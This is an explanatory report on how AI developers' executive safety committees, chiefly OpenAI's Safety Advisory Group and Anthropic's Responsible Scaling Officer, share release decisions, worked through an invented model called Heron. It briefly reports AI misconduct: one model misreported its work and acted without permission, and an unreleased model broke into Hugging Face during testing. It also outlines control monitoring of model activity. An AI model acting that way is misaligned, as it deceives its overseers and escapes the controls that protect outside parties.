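# How executive safety committees at AI developers divide decision authority among departments with conflicting interests

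## What is an executive safety committee, and why do its members disagree?

An executive safety committee is a standing group of senior managers from several departments of an AI developer. It reviews evidence of a model's dangers and recommends or decides what the company may do with the model. AI developers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which build the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Their committees deal mainly with a few severe harms: a model might break into computer systems, act against its operators' instructions, or help someone make a biological weapon.

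The committee works from a safety framework, a published policy that sets out which model capabilities require which safeguards and who judges whether those safeguards are in place. Questions come up at three stages, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* is divided the same way. During research, the company has to contain an unfinished model. Once its own staff use the model, the company has to monitor how the model behaves. After release, it also has to guard against misuse by people outside the company.

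A practical reason to mix departments is that the people who know what a model can do, what customers want from it and how a court might judge it seldom work in the same one. OpenAI's committee is the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI (2025) described as "a cross-functional body" in an update on its voluntary commitments.

### One model, four levels of decision

The model Heron and its developer, staff and figures are invented. The order of events loosely follows OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The terms in italics are *decision rights* (recognised powers over a particular kind of decision) or related terms.

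Heron writes software and can work alone for hours. The company plans to release it on 1 March. The testing team, the lowest of the four levels, switches off Heron's safeguards to find out what a determined attacker could get from it, and has it try to break into twenty practice networks. Heron gets into nine, compared with two for the previous model. The company's safety framework requires strong safeguards before the release of any model that can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Nobody was defending the practice networks, so the researcher who led Heron's training doubts that the result counts. The lead tester thinks it does, and she *escalates* the question, which means she passes an unresolved disagreement to a higher level for decision.

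She also submits a report on the safeguards. The main one is a filter that blocks requests for help with attacks. The company hired specialists to defeat it, and they succeeded in 6 of 200 attempts. The risk that remains with the safeguards in place is called *residual risk*, and someone must accept or refuse it.

Both matters go to the executive safety committee, which consists of the heads of research, product, sales, security, legal and safety, and is chaired by the head of safety. All six agree to treat Heron as dangerous enough to need the strong safeguards, because none of them can rule out that it is. They disagree about the date. Safety, legal and security want six more weeks to build a system that watches customers' accounts for signs of an attack. Research, product and sales want to keep 1 March and improve the filter in the meantime. The chair breaks the tie, and the committee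 *recommends* the delay, meaning that it proposes the delay but someone else can still refuse it.

That someone is the chief executive, the *final decision-maker*, whose decision stands unless the board reverses it. Only she can *approve* the release, which means giving the consent it needs to go ahead. She chooses to release Heron to 300 vetted companies on 1 March and to everyone else six weeks later. This is an *override*, a decision by a higher authority to proceed against a recommendation or to reverse a decision already made. She also *accepts the residual risk*, which means that she, not the committee, is now responsible for the judgement that a filter with a 3% failure rate under expert attack is good enough for those 300 customers.

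On 26 February the head of security discovers that a single engineer could copy Heron's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from the launch servers. She holds a *veto* over releases that expose a model to theft. A veto is a power to stop a decision that the final decision-maker cannot set aside alone, so the chief executive would need the board's agreement to go ahead. Engineers close the gap in eight days and Heron goes out on 6 March. (The veto is there for illustration; OpenAI's committee has none.)

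The board safety committee, a group of directors who oversee the executives' safety decisions, reads the file last. It lets the limited release stand but reverses the plan for a general release on a fixed date. The public will get Heron only when the monitoring works. This is another override, in this case of the chief executive. OpenAI's equivalent is the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the company's non-profit arm.

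The outcome of a disagreement depends heavily on which right the committee holds. If Heron's committee had held a veto over release, the same three-to-three split with the same chair would have delayed the release by six weeks, unless the board had agreed to lift the veto.

### What each department stands to lose

Developers seldom publish the targets they set for department heads, so the table is an inference from the work each department does. It does not show any company's bonus plan.

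| Department | What its head has to deliver | What a delay costs it | What a harmful release costs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | More capable models, ahead of rivals | Lost lead; staff and computers tied up with the old model | Tighter limits on later experiments |
| Product | Users, and launches on schedule | A missed launch, and features that depended on it | Withdrawal of the product; users leave |
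| Sales | Revenue and signed contracts | Customers sign with a competitor | Cancelled contracts; warier buyers |
| Security | No break-ins and no stolen models | Little | Blame for the theft or attack |
| Legal | Compliance; few lawsuits and fines | Claims from customers, if the company promised a date | Lawsuits and official investigations |
| Safety | Dangers found and fixed before release | Little directly, but goodwill among colleagues | Failure at its main task |

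A delay costs the company money within weeks, and the head of sales can estimate how much. A harmful release may never happen, and if it does, most of the damage falls on people outside the company. Research, product and sales therefore have a reason to give the danger too little weight. The heads of safety and security have a bias too, because a delay does them little harm and they can easily ask for more caution than the evidence warrants.

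Evidence on executives' pay comes mostly from companies other than AI developers. *AI in Incentive Plans*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, covers public companies in general. In 28% of the companies it identified, directors consider AI when judging an executive's individual performance, looking at such things as adoption across the business. One financial firm's targets combine governance, adoption and deployment milestones. Boards sometimes pay executives for getting AI into use, but how strongly AI developers do so is not public.

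Managers also disagree because they see different evidence. Heron's head of sales spends the week with customers who want the model, while the lead tester has watched it break into nine networks. Both can honestly report what they know and still reach opposite conclusions. Even people who work on safety have different outlooks. In 2025, OpenAI had one team forecasting catastrophic risks, others researching how to make models follow human intent, and others enforcing its usage policies against customers. People who handle misuse every day may well worry about different failures than people who forecast rare disasters.

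None of this requires bad faith. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, attributes the pressure to competition and to companies' judging themselves against rules they wrote, and explicitly not to negligence. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 model launches at OpenAI before resigning in October 2026, puts more weight on temperament. In the passages quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he describes a culture that begins from "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. The two explanations are compatible, but they suggest different repairs: new incentives will not do much for a manager who sincerely expects to fix whatever goes wrong. (Whether managers also come to identify with their own departments is a further question, with its own research.)

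### Facts, acceptable risk and resources

A little arithmetic helps to show what Heron's committee is arguing about. Suppose that the six-week delay costs the company $60 million, and that a serious attack with Heron's help would do $10 billion of damage. On a plain cost-benefit view, the delay is worth it when

(p₀ − p₁) × H > C

where p₀ is the chance of such an attack if Heron goes out on schedule, p₁ is the chance after the extra work, H is the damage and C is the cost of the delay. With these figures the extra work has to cut the chance by more than 0.6 percentage points.

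The head of safety believes that the delay would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, avoiding $100 million in expected damage. The head of research believes that it would cut the risk from 0.4% to 0.2%, avoiding $20 million. They disagree about facts, and the remedy is better evidence, such as a test on networks with people defending them, an outside expert's assessment, or a written argument that sceptics can challenge.

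Real tests leave room for such disputes. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari reports Anthropic's warning that single-prompt tests may not reveal how a model behaves over a longer conversation. For decisions under such uncertainty, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats any one measurement of a model's abilities as a minimum, and describes classing models as over a danger threshold when the company could not rule that out. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, goes further and calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) continues. The ideal is a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI concedes that the same rigour is hard to reach with AI models.

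Suppose the whole committee accepts the research head's numbers. The formula favours 1 March, but the head of legal still objects. He thinks a 1-in-250 chance of disaster is too high for people who never agreed to take it, whatever the delay costs. Colleagues may also differ over whose losses to count. If the company expected to pay only a tenth of the damage and counted only its own losses, the extra work would have to cut the chance of disaster by 6 percentage points instead of 0.6 to justify the delay. More testing cannot settle a disagreement about acceptable risk. It helps if the company sets a limit before it has a particular model and launch date in view, and names a person who answers for exceeding it.

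OpenAI faced a choice of this sort in September 2026 with a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and had not done, and more likely to go ahead without permission. It was also less "lazy", meaning less likely to give up on difficult work. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, described "a trade off" between those qualities in a statement to CBS News, reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Tests could measure how much each quality had changed, but someone still had to decide how much honesty and restraint to give up for persistence. OpenAI held the model back and announced that decision a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often launched products.

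Written limits on risk can be vague. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI classifies an incident as severe if it causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds "acceptable" levels. It does not state how probable such an incident must be before the risk becomes unacceptable. The UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists definitions of harms and acceptable risks first among the things missing from AI safety rules. Companies can also change their limits. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that outside reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause.

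All six managers could agree that the risk is too high and still not provide the resources to reduce it. Heron's monitoring system needs twelve engineers, who work for the product department, and computing power that research has reserved for its next model. A better test or a clearer limit would not solve this. Someone who controls both budgets has to assign the engineers and computing power, preferably well before launch. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate has that duty and also makes the release decision.

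The three get mixed up in meetings. A head of product who cannot spare twelve engineers may find it easier to say that the practice networks were unrealistic. The chair can often separate the three by asking members what result would change their minds, and whether they would still object if the engineers came from another department. If no result would change a member's mind, the disagreement probably isn't about the test.

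### What outsiders can see

Published policies are the easiest evidence to get. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and finds provisions on accountability in those of 12 developers. The provisions establish who is supposed to decide. For major releases, developers also publish safety reports, often called "system cards", with test results and some reasons for the decision. Developers keep the fuller record internal. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises to document its committee's decisions and reasoning, and it lets employees, but not the public, request a summary.

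Court filings occasionally make internal messages and sworn testimony public, but only on matters under litigation. Press reports cover more subjects but are harder to check. In August 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026), OpenAI denied this, but neither side disputed that senior staff in existing teams were now responsible for areas such as biological and cyber risk. OpenAI also slowed work on its next model that month but did not say who made the decision.

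Former employees know more than reporters do, but they usually speak after a falling-out. Robinson wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without enough care. The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* reports the company's reply that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to. Both could be true, because Robinson criticized the general level of care, while OpenAI cited occasions when it stopped. A dispute over three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed the same month is even harder to judge. In an open letter to the board, its safety committee and the Safety Advisory Group, the researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage staff from speaking up. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company says they mishandled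 sensitive information in ways that went beyond what their letter described, but it declined to give details.

Outside assessors may eventually narrow the gap. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let staff from four organisations work inside the company. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for one of the four, Apollo Research. Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it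 or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may disclose that OpenAI refused. Those terms are better suited to studying how a model behaves than to finding out who objected to its release.

Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board safety committee in September 2026, urges the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is one attempt to judge them from outside. Its review panel graded nine developers and gave none of them better than a C+ overall. Grades and results can show that a company is careless, but not how its managers were divided. That would require minutes and voting records, which developers almost never release.

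The disputes that become public are also unrepresentative. Most surface because somebody lost and then resigned, sued or spoke to a reporter. When a head of safety asks for six more weeks and the chief executive agrees, outsiders see the model's release but don't learn about the request.

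## Who makes the final decision at each leading AI developer?

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides whether to release a model after hearing from the Safety Advisory Group. At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with the Responsible Scaling Officer. Neither company's published rules give a committee of executives the power to stop a release. Anthropic's rules are less clear about what happens when its two decision-makers disagree, and both companies' rules are unclear about how safe a person's job is after they advise against a launch.

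### OpenAI: one decision-maker and an advisory group

Appendix B of OpenAI's safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (revised in April 2025), assigns every final decision to "OpenAI Leadership", which OpenAI defines as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. That one person decides whether to release a model and accepts any residual risk. OpenAI does not limit whom the chief executive can designate, so the choice could be the head of the department that built the model.

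Leadership also appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and its chair. Members serve for one year and can be reappointed, and OpenAI expects the chair to rotate. OpenAI says this is meant to keep experienced people while bringing in fresh perspectives. It also means that a member who has spent the year recommending delays depends on the person who wanted to launch for reappointment. OpenAI does not say whether leadership can remove a member before the year is up, and it does not reserve seats for particular departments. The group is meant to be cross-functional, but a group with one safety specialist and five managers from research and product would arguably qualify.

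The chair "makes any final decisions needed for the SAG", and OpenAI has not published a voting rule. In the Heron example, the chair broke a three-to-three tie. OpenAI's wording would also let the chair overrule the other five members. This stops a divided group from stalling, but it means the chief executive chooses who controls the group's advice. The group has to give leadership its reasons, but OpenAI does not require it to report how many members disagreed.

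If Heron were an OpenAI model, the group would review it because the framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release. (It also covers some agents that only employees use, major changes to how customers can use an existing model, and updates with unexpectedly large gains in ability.) The testers would submit their results in a Capabilities Report. The group could then find that Heron had crossed a danger threshold, find that it had not, or ask for a more thorough study.

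If the group found that Heron had crossed the threshold, it would review a Safeguards Report, which must set out how the harm could happen, how well each safeguard works, how much risk remains, and the report's own limitations. The group could recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose an alternative, such as release to vetted customers only. It can also consult outside experts. OpenAI wants the group's recommendations to be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", so a head of safety who wants six more weeks would have a stronger case if they explained why a narrower remedy won't work.

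The group itself approves the threat models, which describe how a model could lead to severe harm, and makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. OpenAI does not explain how this fits with leadership's power over "all final decisions". The most natural reading is that the group decides what the framework applies to and how dangerous a model is, while the chief executive decides what to do about it.

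OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of the framework and into its other policies, so a dispute about an unusually persuasive model would not automatically have reached the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI has since addressed manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union, though it calls its approach to that risk exploratory.

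The tightest limit on the group is OpenAI's rule that it cannot "filibuster", meaning block a decision by dragging out the debate. Leadership can decide without the group's participation. This makes sense in an emergency, when the chief executive may have to withdraw a model within hours. But the framework already has a fast track for urgent risks, and the rule applies whether or not a decision is urgent or improves safety. It would also let the chief executive release Heron while the group was still arguing about the filter. OpenAI could have let the chief executive stop a model alone but required a recommendation from the group before any release.

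The board can reverse the chief executive's decision or order a different course. Its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, but Appendix B mentions the power to reverse them only for the board. The chief executive can go ahead without waiting for either. A reversal may then come too late to help much, since withdrawing a model does not undo an attack already carried out with it.

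Another board, that of OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversees severe risks in the EU, where the company provides OpenAI's most powerful models. OpenAI does not expressly give this board the power to block a release, and refers readers back to Appendix B for details of how it makes release decisions.

### What OpenAI changed in 2026

During testing in July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI found that its next model, Astra, might have reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company then announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. Most of the framework's text dated from December 2023, and OpenAI no longer thought it suited the systems the company was building.

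OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version of its framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* rated the model Critical, the highest level in the existing framework. Four weeks later, the company was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", according to a statement in The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. That statement was about safeguards during training, so it may refer to a separate document. For now, Appendix B is the best guide to who decides on a release.

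Astra's classification exposes a gap in OpenAI's April 2025 framework. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but Appendix B has no separate procedure for ending the halt. The chief executive, who has the power to make final decisions, would presumably decide when to end it. The person under the most pressure to restart the work would then also judge whether the conditions for restarting it were met.

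Appendix B also gives little guidance on models still in testing, because OpenAI organised it around releases. If OpenAI's forecasts suggest a severe risk before release, the company may apply the framework at a point it chooses during training, but it does not state who chooses. The Hugging Face break-in was a problem of this kind. OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on the model that escaped, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin.

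The August measures did give people further down the company a duty to stop work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how it operates:

1. Automated classifiers watch a model's activity as it produces each token (a word or part of a word).
2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which look for such things as data theft or attempts to get around safeguards.
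3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing.
4. Likely breaches of critical security boundaries go to the safety, security and research teams. If these teams cannot determine within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

If everyone meets the targets, a serious concern leads to a pause within about an hour. The chief executive can go ahead with a disputed release while the advisers are still divided, but under the alert rule, work stops unless the teams can clear it. A security engineer therefore doesn't have to prove that the danger is real, which takes off some of the pressure.

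The alert rule applies to reward-based training and tests involving tools, for models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. Since 7 August it has also applied whenever Astra uses tools. It does not determine whether a product should go on sale. It is also unclear whose view prevails if the research department considers an alert false and the security department isn't sure, or who can authorise a restart.

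In November, OpenAI described a more general system of checks, which now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use and again before public release. The company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the board's committee. That wording does not specify who conducts the review or who makes the determination.

"May" could simply reflect the number of checks, since the group could hardly examine every one during months of training and specialists can sensibly handle the routine ones. It could also mean that the group's involvement has become optional for important steps too, which would be less reassuring. Appendix B still makes the group responsible for reviewing every release within the framework, so the two documents are compatible if "may" refers only to smaller decisions. OpenAI could clear this up by listing the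 decisions that always go to the group.

### Anthropic: the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on whether a model is safe enough. Version 2.2 of the company's safety framework, from May 2025, calls this the "ultimate determination." Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 2026, uses the same phrase, although the rest of the policy has been thoroughly rewritten. Neither version has an executive safety committee that reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation.

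The nearest equivalent is the Executive Risk Council, a security body that Anthropic planned in October 2024. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), the council would oversee security programmes and have the backing of senior executives. Anthropic called its descriptions of these plans non-binding. The council has no role in approving models under version 2.2 or version 3.4 of the policy.

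The questions that the chief executive and the officer must decide have changed considerably. Under version 2.2, staff wrote a Capability Report arguing that a model was safely below each danger threshold. If the two officials were not convinced, Anthropic had to treat the model as having crossed the threshold. Staff then wrote a Safeguards Report, and the same two people decided whether the protections met a standard set in advance. If the protections fell short, Anthropic had to restrict the model. The officials had considerable discretion in deciding these fairly narrow questions.

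Version 3.4 replaces both documents with a Risk Report every three to six months. Internal experts draft it, other staff criticise it, and the chief executive and the officer approve it. These two decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and rule on any development or release plans that follow from it. The report must include an explanation of whether the benefits of Anthropic's models justify their risks. By approving that explanation, they in effect accept the risk, though Anthropic does not use OpenAI's language of accepting residual risk. Whether the benefits justify the risks is a broader question than the one they decided before, and it leaves more to their discretion.

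| Matter | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's main responsibility | Reducing catastrophic risk, mainly through the policy | Implementing the policy |
| What the two officials rule on | Reports on a model's abilities and safeguards | A periodic Risk Report and the plans that follow from it |
| When the directors hear | Before the company goes ahead | Promptly after approval |
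| When the directors must approve | Not for individual decisions | When a comparison with competitors plays a major role |
| Who receives complaints about breaches | The officer, with a route to directors if the complaint is about the officer | A choice of people, including an executive who does not report to the officer |
| What happens if the two officials disagree | Not stated | Not stated |

Anthropic promises to publish a separate analysis if, between reports, it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It does not specify that both officials must approve that analysis. The officer's listed duties include approving "relevant model development or deployment decisions", so the policy clearly names only the officer as an approver for such a release. In practice the chief executive would surely be involved as well.

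Some internal uses of a model may get their fullest review after they have begun. If Anthropic starts using a powerful model internally between two Risk Reports, the next report has to discuss how the company made that decision and whether it still looks reasonable. This is useful because executives know they will have to defend the choice in writing, but it doesn't give anyone a chance to stop the model from being used in the first place.

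#### If the two disagree

Suppose that Heron were an Anthropic model, and that the officer wanted six more weeks while the chief executive wanted to keep the 1 March release date. The policy assigns the decision to the chief executive "and" the officer, which literally means that both must agree. The officer could then veto the release, and it would be delayed. But the policy also calls the officer "a designated member of staff", and in most companies a member of staff does not overrule the chief executive. On that reading, the officer could only advise, and Heron would be released on 1 March. They could take the dispute to the board, which would be sensible, but the policy contains no procedure for doing so.

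Under version 2.2, Anthropic would resolve unclear passages by following the judgement of the "Responsible Scaling Officer or CEO", but this rule did not settle disputes between those two people. Both versions also make the officer responsible for judgement calls about what the policy means. An officer could use that power to insist that both approvals are necessary, but would need courage and confidence of keeping the job.

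Anthropic's policy promises to maintain the position of Responsible Scaling Officer but does not state who appoints the officer, for how long, or who can dismiss them. The policy therefore does not show how strong the officer's veto is. If the chief executive alone can appoint and dismiss the officer, the veto is weak, because a chief executive who cannot overrule the officer can appoint a more agreeable one. If dismissal needs the board's consent, the veto is much stronger.

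Anthropic does not name the officer in the policy or bar them from holding another post. An officer who also ran research would understand the models well and have the standing to argue with the chief executive, but would be approving their own department's work. A full-time officer would have less to lose from a delay but might find it harder to learn what the researchers know. Only the full-time officer would clearly have central safety authority, meaning decision rights held outside the departments whose work they judge.

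The officer has a wider role than a member of OpenAI's advisory group. The officer reviews major contracts for consistency with the policy and oversees whether the safety work has enough resources. Under version 2.2, if a model fell just short of a danger threshold, the officer could also act alone to limit further training until stronger safeguards were ready. Version 3.4 does not list that power among the officer's duties.

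Before version 3.4, the officer who approved a model also received staff complaints that the company had broken the rules in approving it. Version 3.4 reduces this conflict of interest. Staff can now complain to an executive who does not report to the officer, and complaints about the officer must go to at least one director. The board also receives quarterly updates on complaints, including unfounded ones.

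Anthropic already has a clear rule for one kind of disagreement. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy requires an outside review when a Risk Report covers a model that has reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research and the public version of the report leaves out important information. Any one of four parties can decide that too much is missing: the Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board, or the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body with a role in Anthropic's governance. A chief executive who thought the published version was adequate therefore could not prevent the review. A similar rule for releases would let either the officer or the chief executive delay a model until the board had considered it.

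### Who can relax the rules

At OpenAI, the chief executive decides on changes to the Preparedness Framework, including the rules that limit the chief executive's own decisions. The Safety Advisory Group first reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, which then goes through the standard process. A chief executive who finds a safety rule inconvenient may prefer to change it rather than break it, although the board can reverse the change.

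At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. This keeps the two executives from rewriting the policy on their own in the week of a launch, but it does not prevent changes that the directors also want. According to its own history of the policy, Anthropic put a comprehensive rewrite and three further revisions into effect between February and May 2026, and version 3.4 followed in July.

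OpenAI's legal department runs the process for changing the company's Frontier Governance Framework and determines which updates are necessary. This gives it more influence over the framework than over releases, where it has no reserved place. The Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief information security officer, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership can all propose changes. Product and sales can do so only through executive leadership. OpenAI presents important changes to the board's safety committee and the Irish directors "for oversight", but does not state that either must approve them.

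Competition is the most tempting reason to relax a safeguard. Suppose a rival releases a model that is as good as Heron at breaking into networks and has no filter. Heron's head of research argues that attackers can now use the rival's model, so a weaker filter on Heron would make little difference. This is an argument about marginal risk, the danger a company adds to what already exists. It is sometimes correct, but every developer can make it as soon as one of them behaves badly.

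Both companies allow the argument, with different safeguards. OpenAI can lower its requirements if it has rigorously confirmed that another developer has released such a system without comparable protections. It must also judge that lower requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly admit the change, and remain more protective than the other developer. OpenAI does not name a special decision-maker for these conditions, so under its ordinary process the chief executive would decide.

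At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer cannot approve the Risk Report on their own if a marginal-risk argument plays "a major role" in the decision to proceed. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both explicitly approve it too. This is the clearest limit on executives' authority in either company's rules, and it applies where commercial pressure is likely to be strongest. However, the extra approvals slow the decision, and directors may know less about the model than the people asking for permission.

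The trigger is its weak point because Anthropic does not state who decides whether the argument plays a major role or only a supporting one. The officer probably does, since the officer is responsible for interpreting the policy. Two executives who wanted to avoid a vote could base their case mainly on the strength of the filter and mention competitors only briefly. The directors might notice, because they receive the report along with staff criticisms of it, but they receive both only after the approval.

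### The written rules compared

Google divides responsibility among a Launch Review forum, a Responsibility and Safety Council, an AGI Safety Council and an AGI Futures Council. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks.) It is unclear from the names which of these bodies can approve a launch and which can only advise, so Google's row in the table is open. The rows for Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and xAI are also open, though an open row does not mean that a company lacks rules.

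In the table, "not stated" means the company's policy has no published rule on the point, and "not researched" means the policy has not been checked.

| Company | Recommending body | Final decision-maker | Deadlock rule | Appointing power | Route of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate, who also accepts residual risk | The chair settles the group's position; the chief executive can decide without the group | Chief executive or delegate appoints the members and the chair; removal not stated | The board can reverse a decision or order a different course |
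| Anthropic | No committee; internal experts draft the Risk Report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Not stated | Not stated, for either appointment or removal of the officer | Not stated; the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report if marginal risk plays a major role |
| Google | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| Microsoft | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
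| Meta | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| Amazon | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |
| xAI | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched | Not researched |

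## Do executives on a committee act for the company or for their department?

Executives on a committee act for both the company and their department, and the balance depends partly on how the chief executive runs the company. Managers tend to notice their own department's problems, although later studies suggest that this tendency is weaker than a famous early experiment implied. Whether they argue openly or lobby in private seems to depend more on the chief executive's power than on how much they disagree. Most of this research covers ordinary companies and measures profits, sales or teamwork, so it is only indirect evidence of whether executives would hold back a dangerous model.

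### What managers notice

The classic evidence for departmental loyalty, the tendency to judge company questions from the position of one's own department, is a small experiment that DeWitt Dearborn and Herbert Simon published in 1958. They asked 23 middle managers to read a detailed case about a steel company and name the problem that a new president should deal with first. Six worked in sales, five in production, four in accounting and eight elsewhere. *I'll See It When I Believe It*, a chapter in the book *Decide and Conquer*, reports that 83% of the sales managers (five of six) put sales first, compared with 29% of the others (five of 17).

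The managers were discussing somebody else's company, so they had no obvious reason to slant their answers. Habit is a more likely explanation, because a person who has spent years in sales will quickly spot a sales problem. If the same is true of Heron's committee, the head of sales could overlook a weakness in the filter without meaning to.

The sample is very small, however. If department made no difference, there would be about a 3.5% chance of finding at least five of the six sales managers among the ten people who chose sales. If one of those five had chosen something else, the chance would have been 13%.

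Thirty years after Dearborn and Simon's experiment, James Walsh tested the idea again in *Selectivity And Selective Perception* (1988) and came to a different conclusion. *The selective perception of managers revisited* (Beyer, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 1997) repeated both experiments and traced the difference to their procedures. Dearborn and Simon had asked managers to identify only one problem, but managers noticed a wider range when researchers encouraged them to identify more.

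Beyer and colleagues also found that the links between experience and perception were mostly negative. A manager's background better predicted what they would overlook than what they would notice, which the researchers called "selective imperception". The evidence from outside the classroom is weaker still. *Functional Background as A Determinant of Executives' Selective Perception* (Waller, Huber and Glick, 1995), a field study, found that experience in a particular department had no effect on some of what executives perceived.

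The order of questions may therefore matter for a safety committee. If the chair asks six managers to name the main obstacle to a release, their answers may reflect their departments. Asking each manager for every serious problem they can think of, and ranking the problems afterwards, should produce a broader list. But nobody in these experiments had a launch to defend or a colleague to disappoint, and either could narrow a manager's view more than the experiments suggest.

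### Conflicts that companies leave unresolved

Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that companies seldom work out which problem should come first, which makes differences in what managers notice matter more. In their account, a firm is a coalition of groups with conflicting goals, and it survives through the "quasi-resolution" of conflict. Each department works on its own part of a problem and aims for a result that is good enough. Managers also attend to goals one at a time. The factory might get its steady production schedule this quarter and the sales force its special orders the next, without anyone deciding which matters more. Spare money and staff make these conflicts easier to manage, because they let the company satisfy several groups at once.

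Suppose Heron's safety department has a target of letting fewer than 5% of expert attacks past the filter, and its sales department has a target of launching by the end of March. The filter lets 3% of these attacks through, so a launch on 1 March meets both targets. Everyone can approve it, even though nobody has asked whether a 3% failure rate is low enough for a model that broke into nine of twenty networks.

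Pursuing goals one at a time makes sense when mistakes are easy to reverse. A company that neglects its customers for a quarter can often win them back, but it cannot undo an attack. OpenAI tightened its controls after the Hugging Face break-in, which fits Cyert and March's description. It also fits a simpler explanation, that managers who were not in conflict learned something alarming and reacted.

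Cyert and March drew on case studies of a few firms and on computer models, so their theory is a better guide to what to look for than to how often it happens.

Sharp differences between departments can also be useful. In *Organization and Environment* (1967), Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch compared ten companies that made plastics, packaged food or containers. They measured how much the research, production and sales departments differed in their goals, time horizons and ways of working, and how well the departments coordinated. Departments that differed more usually found it harder to work together. Yet in plastics, where markets and technology were changing fast, the most successful firms had departments that differed sharply and coordinated well.

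The successful firms relied on go-betweens whose outlook lay between the departments' and who had influence because colleagues respected their expertise. Their managers also confronted disagreements directly. By this reasoning, Heron's developer needs the lead tester's suspicion, the head of sales's knowledge of customers, and someone both of them trust to explain each to the other. It should not look for a head of safety who thinks like the head of product. However, evidence from ten companies cannot show whether coordination made the firms successful, because successful firms may simply have more time and money to spend on it.

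### How a powerful chief executive changes the argument

Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988), in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, found that managers did not scheme more wherever they disagreed more, contrary to what Cyert and March's account might suggest. In 1984 and 1985 they studied eight privately held computer firms in the San Francisco Bay Area, each with 50 to 500 employees. They interviewed every member of each top team and traced one major decision per firm, such as whether to build a new product.

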